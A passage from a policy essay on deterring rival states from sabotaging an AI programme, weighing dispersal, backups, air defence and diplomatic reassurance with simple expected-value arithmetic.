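Dispersal, backups and air defense reduce the saboteur's expected gain, so they help whether or not it believes the threat of retaliation. The table shows how much they would have to reduce that gain if sabotage were worth 1,000 units.

| Chance that sabotage works | Expected gain | Chance of nuclear retaliation needed | Would certain conventional retaliation be enough? |
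|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 8.6% | No |
| 30% | 300 | 4.3% | No |
| 10% | 100 | 1.4% | Yes, barely |
| 5% | 50 | 0.7% | Yes |

If the saboteur still thought conventional retaliation was only 50% likely, the sabotage's chance of success would have to fall to about 5% to deter it. Dispersing the program could achieve this in theory. Suppose the victim had several sites, each able to continue the program alone, and an attack on any one had an independent 60% chance of success. The chance of disabling all of them would be 36% with two sites, 8% with five and just under 5% with six.

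Six sites like Colossus 2 would cost over $200 billion, though they could all do useful work in the meantime. The bigger problem is that the sites may share weaknesses. If all six run the same software, malicious code could spoil the work at every one. They may also share a supplier of transformers or cooling equipment, and Brookings notes that disabling such parts can take a large computing cluster offline. Mueller warns that leaving a few weak points exposed can waste the money spent on protecting the rest, because an attacker will choose those. Denial is also weaker when a saboteur loses almost nothing by failing, since it can try again.

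Backups can't replace burned chips, but they reduce what the saboteur gains even from a successful attack. They also cost far less than spare data centers, so they are probably the best first purchase.

Air defense makes most sense around a few very valuable sites. If it stopped missiles and drones, a saboteur would rely more on hackers and insiders, who are harder to identify. Stronger cybersecurity would instead leave missiles as the main option. A missile strike is easier to attribute and more likely to bring retaliation, so it should be easier to deter, but the consequences would be much worse if deterrence failed.

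Private companies would bear much of the cost, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that slow them down unless they are convinced of the danger. Heavy fortification also carries the risk Hendrycks and Khoja warn of, since an alarmed rival might attack before the work was finished. Spreading ordinary data centers around the country would probably alarm a rival less than moving one secret project into a mountain.

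### Giving the rival less to fear

The remaining option is to make the rival less eager to attack. Mueller points out that a government weighs attacking against accepting its current situation, so deterrence can fail even when war looks terrible, if accepting the situation looks worse. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they thought waiting would be worse. Mueller recommends talks with China about shared risks, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power AI will bring. Avoiding exaggeration will be hard while AI companies are trying to impress investors.

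Mazarr goes further, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, with enough openness to make the promise somewhat credible. Neither country would fully trust it. Delaney discusses a more technical commitment, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block anyone from creating a version without that rule. This would directly address the rival's fear, but Washington may not want to give up so much freedom, and China would need a way to verify that the United States had complied.

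Measures that reassure a rival can also conflict with those that protect an AI project. Inspectors who can confirm that a project is harmless also learn where to attack it, and a government that hides its data centers gives its rival more reason to suspect that the project is dangerous. Mueller thinks some measures avoid this problem, including better attribution and many forms of resilience, because they make a country safer without making it more threatening.

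These measures could be combined, so none would have to deter the rival alone. Suppose reassurance lowered the rival's estimate of the danger from 10% to 3%, so that successful sabotage was worth 300 units to it instead of 1,000. Suppose also that dispersal and better security halved the chance of success to 30%, and that clear commitments raised the chance of conventional retaliation to 90%. The rival would then expect to gain 90 units and lose 94.5, which would be just enough to deter it without a nuclear threat. If a breakthrough in the victim's laboratories then raised the rival's estimate to 4%, its expected gain would rise to 120 units and it would attack.
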